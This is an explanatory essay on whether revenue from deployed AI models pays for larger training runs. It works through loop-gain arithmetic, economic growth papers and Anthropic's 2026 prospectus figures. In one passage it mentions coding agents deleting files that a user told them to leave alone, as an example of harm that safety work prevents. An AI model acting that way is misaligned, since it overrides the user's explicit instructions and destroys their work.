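# Does revenue from deployed AI pay for larger training runs?

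## The claim that AI sales pay for bigger models

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Training takes a lot of expensive compute, which means chips, the data centres that house them and the power that runs them. The labs also sell access to their finished models. Many people inside and outside the industry think this creates a loop in which customers pay for today's models and the labs spend the money on compute to train better models, which more customers then buy. If they are right, anything that makes AI easier to sell also speeds up AI development. That would include a good deal of work that looks like quality control or safety research.

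In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), described a "flywheel" in which compute leads to more capable models, better models lead to wider adoption, adoption leads to revenue, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". As evidence, she reported that OpenAI's compute, measured by the electrical power it needs, rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same years, its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion.

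The match between compute and revenue is close, but the loop is only one possible explanation. Friar mostly interprets the figures as compute increasing revenue. In her account, OpenAI could serve more customers because it had more machines, and she believes it would have grown faster with even more. Investors' money could also have increased both. Three yearly figures from one company are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

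### The premises

Taken apart, the claim has six premises:

1. Reliability widens uptake. When a system does a task correctly more consistently, and stays within its instructions, more people and firms use it, or they use it for more.
2. Uptake raises revenue.
3. Revenue brings in money for research, either directly (the lab spends what its customers pay) or through investors who see the sales and put in more.
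4. The lab spends that money on research compute, the compute that goes to experiments and training rather than to customers.
5. More research compute yields better models.
6. Better models sell more, and the loop starts again.

People who sell AI support the premise about reliability, though they have a commercial interest in doing so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that enterprises want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Friar writes that OpenAI introduced paid subscriptions as people demanded "more capability and reliability", but these are separate qualities. Capability concerns the hardest task a system can sometimes do, and reliability concerns how often it gets a task right. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who have no product to sell, also write in the *International AI Safety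 Report* that malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption. None of these sources quantifies the effect.

Uptake need not bring much revenue. OpenAI supports a free tier with advertising and commerce, and a lab can also win users by cutting prices. Bengio and colleagues report that using more compute in a model's initial training still improves the result, though a growing share of recent gains came from techniques that developers apply afterwards. They add that developers "are betting" on compute remaining important. Premise 5 is also a bet when applied to models that do not exist yet.

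The last premise can fail when a firm drops one lab for another lab's better model. The second lab's revenue rises and the first lab's falls. The second lab may well train a bigger model with the extra revenue, but whether AI as a whole advances faster depends on what the first lab cuts.

(The phrase "closing the loop" also circulates with another meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, uses it for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that builds their successors, and takes this to be Anthropic's core business plan. That loop runs through research labour. The one at issue here runs through money.)

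### How a frontier lab earns and spends

Labs mainly charge either a fixed monthly subscription or a price per token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes. Customers who pay by the token often use an API, a connection that lets their own software call the model. Most of Anthropic's revenue is metered in this way, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* quotes the company as expecting metered revenue to stay "the substantial majority of total revenue for the foreseeable future". This matters for the loop because a metered customer who comes to trust the model and uses it twice as much pays roughly double, while a subscriber who does the same costs the lab more and pays nothing extra unless she moves to a more expensive plan.

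Part of this money goes to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell Anthropic's Claude models to their cloud customers and keep a fee. These resales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

Compute is a lab's biggest expense, and the lab uses it for research and for serving customers. A training run is one continuous computation that produces or improves a model. Research compute covers training runs, experiments and the lab's internal use of its own models. Serving, or inference, means running a finished model for customers, and its cost grows with use. Money spent on serving does not pay for training. The two uses can compete for at least some of the same machines. Friar describes OpenAI as training its frontier models on premium hardware and moving high-volume customer traffic to cheaper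 infrastructure.

A lab can own its machines or rent them. Owning requires capital expenditure, which is spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Google DeepMind's parent company builds its own. OpenAI prefers, in Friar's words, "partnering rather than owning", and Anthropic rents from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Labs that rent sign purchase commitments, contracts to pay for future compute, and often owe the money whether or not they use the machines. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has committed at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033 on those terms. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in The Indian Express, explains that a lab must book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use. So a quarter's revenue largely pays for compute that managers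 ordered earlier based on a forecast, and good sales also change the next forecast.

Headlines often mix up revenue and run rate. Revenue is the money a company earned from customers over a stated period, before costs. A run rate, or annualised revenue, takes a recent month or quarter and scales it up to a year. The two can differ widely when a company is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), which gives a run rate of $68 billion. Its actual revenue over the twelve months to the end of that quarter was about half that, at roughly $35 billion by thezvi's figure. Heninger and Kidd (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, avoid run rates because companies publish them only for some months and probably do not choose those months at random. Friar's revenue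 figures for OpenAI are run rates.

Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business. Net profit also includes accounting items that may involve no cash. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. Most of the difference was a charge for the increased value of notes that investors can swap for shares, which rose as the company became more valuable. The net loss is therefore nearly useless for judging whether sales pay for research. Operating profit is also an imperfect measure because it subtracts research costs, so a lab that spent every spare dollar on training would report an operating profit of zero.

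Outsiders could not have made these distinctions with any confidence a year earlier. In 2025, Heninger and Kidd found estimates of Anthropic's 2024 revenue from $200 million to $1 billion. The true figure was $386 million, according to Financial Express, which took it from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). Anthropic filed this prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, on October 26. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so nearly all the detailed accounts come from Anthropic, which may not be typical.

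### What "revenue funds training" can mean

People use these words for at least three different claims. Evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for another.

One version of the claim is that revenue from customers, minus the cost of serving them, covers some or all of a lab's research compute. The lab's accounts can show whether this is true, but not what the lab would have done with less revenue, since investors might have covered the difference.

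Another version of the claim is that sales persuade investors to expect more sales and hand over capital that they would otherwise have kept or put elsewhere. This can be true even of a lab that loses money on every customer. But labs don't necessarily spend the capital they raise right away. Heninger and Kidd openly assume that labs spend most of what they receive on advancing their models. Anthropic's accounts fit that assumption badly. The company had raised $141.1 billion by June 30, 2026, and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the prospectus passage that thezvi quotes. One could conclude that a lack of money does not limit Anthropic's training. But Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, at $900.9 billion, far more than that cash could cover.

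The causal claim is that extra revenue leads to training that would not otherwise have happened. Only this claim would show that the loop speeds up AI.

An invented example makes the difference plain. A lab plans to spend $10 billion on research compute next year, with $6 billion from customers and $4 billion from investors. Then a more reliable model brings in another $1 billion, after serving costs. What happens next is up to the lab, its investors and the chip market:

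- The lab keeps its plan and raises $3 billion from investors instead of $4 billion. Research compute stays at $10 billion.
- The lab wants more compute but the chips are sold out, so it bids up the price or takes capacity from a rival. It may train more. The industry hardly does.
- The lab spends the extra $1 billion on research, which rises to $11 billion.
- The lab spends the extra $1 billion, and investors, impressed by the sales, add another $2 billion. Research rises to $13 billion.

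If the lab raises less from investors, customers' share of the research bill rises from 60% to 70%, but the lab does no extra training. If investors add $2 billion, research spending grows by $3 billion, but customers' share falls to about 54%. This share is therefore a poor guide to how much difference customers' money makes, and it can even move in the wrong direction. Finding out whether the loop speeds up AI requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the extra sales, a comparison that no set of accounts contains.

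The comparison also has to include other labs. If one lab's extra $1 billion came from a competitor's customers, the competitor has $1 billion less revenue, and any cuts it makes to training spending have to be subtracted from the first lab's increase.

### OpenAI's argument of 2019, and the worry that followed

OpenAI's early history shows how far a lab can get without revenue. It began as a nonprofit in 2015. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud compute, staff and supercomputers, because the most dramatic AI systems used the most computational power as well as new algorithms. Since a nonprofit could not easily raise that much, it set up OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The company, then about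 100 people, said it could build the most value by working exclusively on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return later.

Four months on, Microsoft invested $1 billion. In the announcement OpenAI (2019) granted that the most obvious way to cover the cost of compute was to build a product, but said that this "would mean changing our focus", and that it would license some of its technology instead. The money was small next to the ambition. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called it petty cash. By June 2020 OpenAI had a commercial product after all, an API for its GPT-3 models, and OpenAI (2020) gave as one reason for selling access that it "helps us pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts". Fifteen months separate the two positions. (The capped-profit design has since gone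 too. The business has been a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to advance its stated mission, since October 2025, as OpenAI's *Our structure* records.)

So the 2019 argument covered only part of the loop, that compute makes better models and money buys compute. Investors supplied the money because of what the technology might become. This counts against the causal claim, because it shows that training can go ahead on outside capital alone. But the sum was $1 billion, and investors who will bet that much on a research group with no product may want to see customers before they bet $100 billion.

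Some AI safety researchers later inferred that if money buys compute and compute makes models more powerful, then work that makes an awkward model usable helps attract that money, even when the people doing it only wanted the model to behave. Their usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers still disagree about it. Sales may also affect AI development in ways other than funding. OpenAI wrote in 2020 that selling the API had also pushed it to focus more sharply on general-purpose AI.

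Suppose a researcher can spend the next two years either on stopping coding agents from deleting files that a user told them to leave alone, or on a question about future systems that no customer will pay for. The work on coding agents prevents harm now and probably makes the agents easier to sell. If she thinks that faster AI development leaves too little time to make it safe, the extra sales count against that work, and she needs to know roughly how much. She could ignore the effect if it were a hundredth the size of the benefit, but it could decide the matter if it were about as large. Someone who wants AI to arrive sooner would need the same estimate, but would count the extra sales in the work's favor. The researcher also has to ask what happens if she declines. A lab that loses customers over deleted files has a strong reason to fix the problem itself. If it would, she adds only the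 extra revenue the lab earns from having the fix some months earlier.

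## How to measure the strength of the loop

The researcher choosing between coding agents and a question about future systems needs to know how far an extra 1% of revenue goes once the money has been round the loop. Economists describe each link in such a chain with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by one per cent. Multiplying the elasticities round the loop gives the loop gain, g for short. It has three parts:

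- The funding elasticity is the percentage rise in a lab's funding, from customers and investors together, when its revenue rises by 1%.
- The compute elasticity is the percentage rise in research compute when funding rises by 1%.
- The sales elasticity is the percentage rise in revenue when research compute rises by 1%. It combines how much better the models get with how much more customers will pay for better models.

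Reliability is not on the list. It gives the first push, by raising revenue, and the loop gain governs what happens afterwards.

The funding elasticity can vary widely. The invented lab drew $6 billion of its $10 billion research budget from customers, so another $1 billion from them is a rise of 17%. If the lab then raises $1 billion less from investors, its budget stays the same and the elasticity is zero. If investors put in the same amount as before, the elasticity is 0.6, which is the customers' share of the old budget. If investors add another $2 billion, it is 1.8. A chip shortage would lower the compute elasticity instead, because the lab would spend more but get little extra compute.

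### What a push adds up to

Suppose that a lab makes its model more reliable and its revenue settles 1% above where it would otherwise have been. The extra revenue brings in funding, the funding buys research compute, and the better models that result raise revenue by a further g per cent. That increase goes round the loop too and adds g², and so on. The total is

S = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Everything after the 1 is the whole series over again, multiplied by g. So S = 1 + gS, and therefore S = 1/(1 − g). This holds only for g below one. At one or above, every round adds at least as much as the round before, and the total has no limit. (If the extra revenue lasts for a single round only, the effect shrinks from 1% to g, then to g², and eventually disappears, but the sum over all the rounds is the same.)

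Two invented cases show how much the answer depends on g.

| | Weak loop | Strong loop |
|---|---|---|
| Funding elasticity | 0.5 | 1 |
| Compute elasticity | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Sales elasticity | 0.5 | 1 |
| Loop gain, g | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Extra revenue at the start | 1% | 1% |
| After one further round | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| After two further rounds | 1.24% | 2.71% |
| In the end | 1.25% | 10% |

The weak loop eventually turns a push of 1% into 1.25%, and the strong loop turns it into 10%. The strong loop reaches only 2.71% after two further rounds, and it needs six further rounds to pass half of its final effect and 21 to pass nine-tenths. In each round the lab has to raise money, order machines, wait for them, train a model and sell it, which may well take more than a year. If each round takes eighteen months, the strong loop reaches 2.71% three years after the push. Its effect is then about twice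 that of the weak loop, compared with eight times in the end.

Small errors in the elasticities also matter a great deal when the gain is near one. If each elasticity in the strong loop is 10% lower than estimated, the gain is 0.66 and the multiplier falls from 10 to 2.9. If each is 10% higher, the gain is about 1.2 and there is no finite multiplier. The same errors move the weak loop's multiplier only between 1.17 and 1.36. Nobody can measure these elasticities to within 10%, so even if we estimated that the loop was strong, we would know almost nothing about how strong.

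The elasticities can't be read directly off published growth figures. For OpenAI between 2023 and 2025, dividing the growth in revenue by the growth in compute (both in logarithms) gives almost exactly 1. This ratio isn't a sales elasticity, because the compute includes machines that serve customers, and the ratio also reflects everything else that raised revenue over those two years, such as better algorithms and firms getting used to the technology.

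A gain estimated from one company's accounts is also probably too high for AI as a whole. It counts customers taken from rivals, and it misses most of the rise in chip prices that would occur if all the labs bought more chips at once.

### The loop in economic theory

The fullest formal treatment comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Tom Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and most of the paper concerns the loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. But it adds a loop through money, with these variables:

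- Algorithmic efficiency (A) measures how little training compute a lab needs to reach a given level of capability.
- Capabilities (C) depend on algorithmic efficiency, training compute (T) and data (D).
- Algorithmic improvement (Ȧ), the rate at which A rises, depends on human researchers, on the capabilities of the AI systems that help them, on compute for experiments (E) and on compute for running those AI systems (K).
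- Economic output (Y) depends on capabilities. It can stand for a country's GDP or for the revenue of a single AI firm.

Higher output pays for more training compute, data and research compute, which raise capabilities either directly or through better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think this process is "self-evidently already occurring" if it is taken to describe a single firm.

They ask whether the loops are strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that algorithmic efficiency grows faster and faster even if the number of human researchers stays the same. Write e(Y,C) for the elasticity of output to capabilities, and likewise for the other pairs, and let s be the elasticity of algorithmic improvement to existing efficiency. (A low s means that each advance makes the next one harder to find.) The condition is then

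e(Ȧ,C) × e(C,A) / (1 − s)
+ e(Y,C) × [e(C,T) + e(C,D)]
+ e(Y,C) × e(C,A) × [e(Ȧ,E) + e(Ȧ,K)] / (1 − s) > 1

The top line is the research loop, in which better models help find better algorithms. In the middle line, money buys training compute and data. In the bottom line, it buys research compute, which produces better algorithms. The formula applies when s and the middle line are both below one, because either would be enough by itself if it reached one.

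Because the condition is a sum, loops that are too weak alone can be strong enough together. Suppose s, e(Ȧ,C), e(C,A) and e(Y,C) are all 0.5, the responses to training compute and data add up to 0.6, and the responses to research compute add up to 0.5. The research loop then contributes 0.5, spending on training and data adds 0.3, and spending on research compute adds 0.25. The total is 1.05, just over the threshold. If better models brought in no extra revenue, e(Y,C) would be zero and the total would fall to 0.5.

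If the total is below one, progress continues, but it slows down unless something outside the loops, such as the number of human researchers, keeps growing.

The middle line is closest to the loop gain. If training compute is the only thing that accumulates, the two have the same threshold and the same multiplier. A lasting 1% rise in the share of output that goes to compute eventually raises the stock of compute by 1/(1 − g) per cent. But Cunningham and colleagues assume that new compute and data rise one-for-one with output, which in effect sets the product of the funding and compute elasticities to one. This simplification is normal in growth theory, but it assumes, rather than tests, that revenue funds research.

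They do not estimate the current strength of the money loop. That would require five elasticities that nobody has measured well enough, and they leave it for later work, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Their headline estimate covers only the research loop. They calculate that this loop can sustain an acceleration only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. To compare current gains with that threshold, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that using Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that gain is about 9% per point. They think the engineers very likely overestimated, so the true figure is probably lower, though they also think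 it is rising.

Taken at face value, 9% against 15% puts the research loop at about 0.6 of the threshold. By the paper's condition, the two money loops would have to contribute about 0.4 more to reach it, and whether they do is an open question. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, which suggests a weak link from capabilities to GDP. But AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year.

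They also suggest reading Y as a lab's whole budget. The link from capabilities to Y would then include whatever a better model persuades investors to add. On this reading they think current revenue matters less, because expectations among investors largely finance the labs, and they ask for data on how a lab's cost of raising money changes as its models improve. (They wrote this six weeks before Anthropic published its accounts.)

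Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, useful for improving algorithms, from broad ones, useful in the wider economy. The research loop needs only narrow capabilities, so it could speed up inside a lab while customers noticed little. The money loop needs broad ones, because customers have to find the model worth paying for. They also say that if progress still depends on more compute, even minor frictions in putting models to use will slow revenue growth and therefore further scaling. They make this point about politics and regulation, but an unreliable model is also a friction of this kind.

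### The papers underneath

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for acceleration. Its model assumes that ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes ever more research, and that an advance in one research sector raises productivity in the others. Automating research helps offset these diminishing returns because sectors speed each other up and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these two effects together outweigh the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity, or growth without limit, within six years.

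That result can't serve as evidence about the present loop, because the simulation assumes full automation of software research. The money in the model is also the output of a whole economy. The model doesn't include investors deciding whether to back a lab or labs losing customers to each other.

Cunningham and colleagues took their account of data's role from *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), citing a 2025 version. In that paper, data is a by-product of economic activity because doing a task generates records of how people do it, and an AI system can train on those records. Better systems take over more tasks, which generates more data. So a lab's customers might supply useful data as well as money, if the lab is allowed to train on records of what they do.

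In Farboodi and colleagues' model, this loop weakens over time if the amount of capital stays fixed. The share of tasks that people perform keeps falling, but more and more slowly, because for the remaining tasks it is cheaper to pay a person than to buy the compute. Growth becomes explosive only when the economy can reinvest its output in more capital, and data alone is no substitute for that investment.

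The agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because Basil Halperin is an author of both Cunningham's paper and Davidson's, and Andrew Koh of both Cunningham's and Farboodi's. The papers also share a modelling tradition, in which standard growth models assume that doubling the number of effective researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if the work can be divided into useful tasks, done at the same time and put back together. The author still thinks that automated research would probably lead to an explosion of technology, only later. If the same constraint applies to compute, a lab that doubles its experiments every year will get less from each doubling, and a loop gain measured today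 will overstate the gain in a few years.

### Each model as a business of its own

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a simpler way to look at this in 2025 on Cheeky Pint, the podcast of Stripe cofounder John Collison. Collison asked how the business could work when a model costs so much up front and loses its value so quickly. Amodei answered with made-up round numbers, in which each model takes a year to train and earns its money the year after.

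| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result | Revenue minus training cost for the model on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million | none on sale |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million | +$100 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion | +$1 billion |

The company loses more money every year, even though each model that reaches customers earns twice what it cost to train and would be profitable as a separate company. The losses come from training a new, much more expensive model each year before the previous one has brought in all its revenue.

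Amodei called the example "cartoonish" and assumed that the models would still make money after the cost of serving customers. When Collison suggested that a model might pay for itself in nine or twelve months, Amodei declined to make any specific claim. His argument is about how to interpret a lab's losses, and it isn't evidence that any real model has paid for itself. That depends on how much revenue labs have left after paying to serve their customers.

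The numbers also rest on the assumption that the sales elasticity is exactly one, since training costs and revenue both rise tenfold each year. To explain why he expected this, Amodei supposed that spending ten times as much turns a model from a smart undergraduate into a smart PhD student. He said that pharmaceutical companies, when asked how much more the better model is worth, often answer about ten times. He was selling the models and offered no data. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the cost would bring in only 3.2 times the revenue. The $100 million model would still earn $200 million, but the $1 billion model would earn about $630 million and the $10 billion model $2 billion, so neither of the larger models would earn back its cost.

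Amodei saw two ways for the process to end. Models might become too large to make any larger, in which case the lab would stop paying for bigger successors and become a large, very profitable business. Or they might stop improving, in which case the lab would have wasted a lot of money on one last model and the business would return to its earlier size. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (2026), a commentary on the interview, adds a risk he didn't discuss. If free models that anyone can download become about as good within six months of a $10 billion training run, the lab may never earn back double what it spent, or even recover the original $10 billion.

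The example yields a useful formula. Let each model earn r times what it cost, and let its successor cost k times as much. For every dollar that the old model cost, the lab receives r dollars and needs k, so outside capital has to cover k − r out of k. As a share of the next model's cost, that is

1 − r/k

With Amodei's r of 2 and k of 10, outsiders must pay for 80% of every new model, even though every model so far has been a success. That share stays the same each year, but the amount rises from $800 million to $8 billion, and would reach $80 billion if the pattern held for another year.

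The formula applies to a real lab only if r counts just the revenue left after serving costs and resellers' fees. If these take half the revenue, r falls from 2 to 1 and the outside share rises to 90%. The growth of training costs matters at least as much as how well the models sell. Doubling r to 4 while k stays at 10 still leaves outsiders paying 60%, but if r stays at 2 and k drops to 3, they pay only a third, and if k drops to 2, they pay nothing. A lab can therefore start to finance itself without selling any better if its training costs grow more slowly, so interpreting a fall in its dependence on investors requires checking whether sales or cost growth changed.

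The formula shows how much capital a lab needs, but not whether selling more would cause it to train more. That depends mostly on how investors respond to sales. In 2025, Amodei's lab spends $10 billion, of which $2 billion comes from customers. If investors provide $8 billion regardless of sales, a 1% rise in revenue adds $20 million, or 0.2% of the budget, so the funding elasticity is 0.2. If they put in four dollars for every dollar of sales, the same rise adds $100 million, and the elasticity is 1. If all the money goes into research compute at constant prices and Amodei's sales elasticity of 1 holds, the loop gain is 0.2 in the first case and 1 in the second. An initial increase in revenue grows by a quarter and then stops in the first case, but keeps growing indefinitely in the second. The lab's accounts for 2025 would look the same in both cases.

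### Whether revenue keeps rising with compute

Amodei's claim that ten times the spending is worth ten times the money has some theoretical support. A lab trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its hardware allows. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the compute more than doubles the output.

The argument needs two assumptions. Let T be the compute that trains a model and I the compute that runs it for users. First, for a given model, doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. Second, a lab can trade one kind of compute for the other. A model with less training can match one with more by reasoning for longer, or by trying several answers and keeping the best. Suppose that when T is cut by a factor of x, I must rise by a factor of x^c to keep output the same. Cutting T to one unit then requires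 I × T^c units of running compute. With training fixed at one unit, output is proportional to running compute, so the original output is proportional to I × T^c.

Epoch AI puts c at about 1, with substantial uncertainty. At c = 1, a lab that doubles only its training compute doubles its output, while a lab that doubles both training and running compute quadruples it. Epoch AI also describes a hypothetical economy in which AI systems make computer chips and all the chips are used to train and run AI systems. The growth rate then rises with each doubling of the chips.

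The trade-off has limits, as Epoch AI acknowledges. It usually works over only a few orders of magnitude, but this doesn't matter much, because the argument holds as long as a lab keeps the ratio of training to running compute within that range. A more serious limit is that a model probably stops improving at any particular task after a certain amount of training. Returns would then increase for some number of doublings and stop increasing after that.

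A lab's revenue depends on prices as well as output, but Epoch AI sets prices aside. If buyers will take four times as much output only at half the price, quadrupling output doubles revenue. With the same demand, doubling training compute would raise revenue by 41%, a sales elasticity of 0.5 rather than the 1 that constant prices would give. If the price has to fall to a quarter, quadrupling output doesn't raise revenue at all, even though the lab's compute bill has doubled.

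Another objection is that the lead gained from larger training runs may not last, depending on which measure of performance customers value. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier models, whose developers increase training spending exponentially, with "meek" models, whose developers spend the same amount every year. Better chips and algorithms improve both, but the meek models improve more slowly. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right, the meek models eventually catch up because the frontier models can't improve past the limit. On a measure without a limit, the gap can last forever, as long as the measure doesn't rise too slowly with compute.

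They give the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct as often as possible. Since it can't be correct more than 100% of the time, she will notice less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest tasks he can at an acceptable error rate, and a bigger model will always let him hand over longer ones.

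Accuracy can belong on either side, depending on how much rare errors matter to the customer. More accuracy stops being useful to someone who needs only 99%, but not to someone who gains as much from going from 99% to 99.9% as from 90% to 99%. Using a common scaling law and some idealised assumptions about how errors arise, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate through compute alone takes about 90 times as much training compute. At Amodei's pace of ten times a year, that is nearly two years of growth.

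Their results concern performance in the very long run, and applying them to revenue takes a further step. A lab might keep customers who could manage with a cheaper model, because switching is inconvenient, or it might sell more of the same service. Still, the engineer who checks her agent every few hours will eventually have little reason to pay for the next model. If most of a lab's customers are like her, r falls with each generation, and outsiders have to pay for a larger share of each new model even though they have less reason to fund it.

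## What AI companies have left after serving their customers

In Amodei's example, customers pay for only a fifth of each new model. Real labs don't keep separate accounts for each model, but a similar fraction can be calculated from their totals. This self-financing ratio is the revenue left after serving, partner and marketing costs, divided by spending on research compute. If the ratio is 1 or above, that remaining revenue could cover all of the lab's research compute.

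### Anthropic's first halves of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's prospectus gives its revenue, its total compute bill and the cost of serving customers. It doesn't give research compute separately, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates it from the other figures.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
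| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving cost | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Research compute, including internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Share of revenue left after serving, partner and marketing costs | 2% | 66% |
| The same in dollars | $0.02 billion | $10.7 billion |
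| Self-financing ratio, at most | 0.02 | 1.8 |

The estimate for research compute is a minimum, and the ratio is therefore a maximum, because the estimate assumes that serving free users took as much compute as the accounts allow. If serving them took none, research compute in the first half of 2026 was closer to $6.6 billion and the ratio was about 1.6.

Sales covered about a fiftieth of Anthropic's research compute in early 2025. A year later, they could have covered all of it with several billion dollars to spare. Research compute rose fivefold over the same period, so the whole improvement came from higher sales and from Anthropic keeping a larger share of them.

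Revenue grew fourteenfold while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold. Each dollar spent on serving brought in $1.14 in early 2025 and $6.84 a year later. Some of this improvement came from efficiency, but Tom's Hardware notes that a shortage of compute probably also held down the serving bill. Anthropic said that customers wanted more than it could supply. A lab whose machines are always in use wastes little of the capacity it pays for and has less reason to cut prices. Anthropic had also bought the capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, when it was a far smaller company. So part of the 1.8 ratio reflects demand that exceeded the company's plans, and the ratio could fall as more of the capacity it has since ordered arrives.

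Anthropic runs its compute as one pool and doesn't disclose how it divides it, but during the shortage about two-thirds went to research and internal use while paying customers wanted more. If those customers would have paid anything like $6.84 per dollar of serving compute, Anthropic gave up a lot of revenue to keep its research going. This suggests that research doesn't just get the compute that customers leave over, and that Anthropic might have protected much of it even if sales had been lower.

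### What the ratio omits

AI companies also have to pay their researchers. Anthropic had about $4.8 billion left in the first half of 2026 after paying for serving, partners, marketing and an estimated amount of research compute. It still reported an operating loss of $693 million, so its other costs came to about $5.5 billion. These include salaries, administration and $2.2 billion of pay in shares, a figure from OnlyCFO (2026), a newsletter for finance chiefs.

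A stricter ratio would count the whole research budget, including staff. OnlyCFO calculates that Anthropic's profit margin after serving costs would drop to 55.5% if half of research and development counted as a cost of serving. That implies a research budget of about $9.7 billion. The $10.7 billion left from sales after serving costs only just covers this, at 1.1 times, and the company's other running costs exceeded the surplus.

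Cash flow looks better than the operating result because paying staff in shares costs the company no money at the time. In the same half-year, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash, and it spent $482 million on capital expenditure. That left $3.4 billion, even though the company reported an operating loss. Cash flow is arguably the better guide to whether customers could pay for the compute.

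### The third quarter

Anthropic amended its prospectus on November 2 to add results through the end of September. The table combines those operating results with figures from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company. The compute figures for the first two quarters follow from the half-year total and from Anthropic's revenue of $2.08 per dollar of compute in the second quarter.

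| 2026 | Revenue | All compute | Revenue minus compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.3 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $6.0 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $7.1 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and its compute spending rose by $4.3 billion. About 80 cents of each extra dollar went on extra compute, before payments to partners and salaries. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year agreements, according to ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). It expects to use more short-term contracts in the near term.

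The loss of $567 million also includes a $2 billion charge for a scheme that matches donations, which involved no cash. Without that charge, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic publishes an "adjusted" operating profit that leaves out both donations of this kind and pay in shares. This was $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue, compared with $2.2 billion and 19% in the second quarter. (Some reports give other numbers. PYMNTS (2026) has an adjusted margin of 11%, revenue of $16.8 billion and $1.70 of revenue per dollar of compute, but these figures predate the amended prospectus, which implies $1.72.)

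The self-financing ratio for the third quarter is unknown because the available figures don't separate serving costs from research compute. The ratio could also mislead, because it depends on how a lab classifies its spending. Suppose a lab has $10 billion left after serving and marketing and spends $5 billion on research compute, for a ratio of 2. If its accountants reclassify $2 billion of that research compute as serving costs, the lab has $8 billion left and spends $3 billion on research compute. The ratio rises to 2.7, but the surplus is still $5 billion. When a lab uses the same machines for serving and research, the surplus is a safer measure than the ratio, and revenue minus all compute is safer still.

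On that last measure, Anthropic did $1.1 billion better in the third quarter than in the second, but it needed $5.4 billion more revenue to do so.

### Profit with and without research

Labs can present the same half-year as a profit or a loss, depending on whether they report gross or operating profit. Gross profit is revenue minus serving costs, so it leaves out research compute, which operating profit subtracts. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a gross margin of 85% and an operating margin of −4%.

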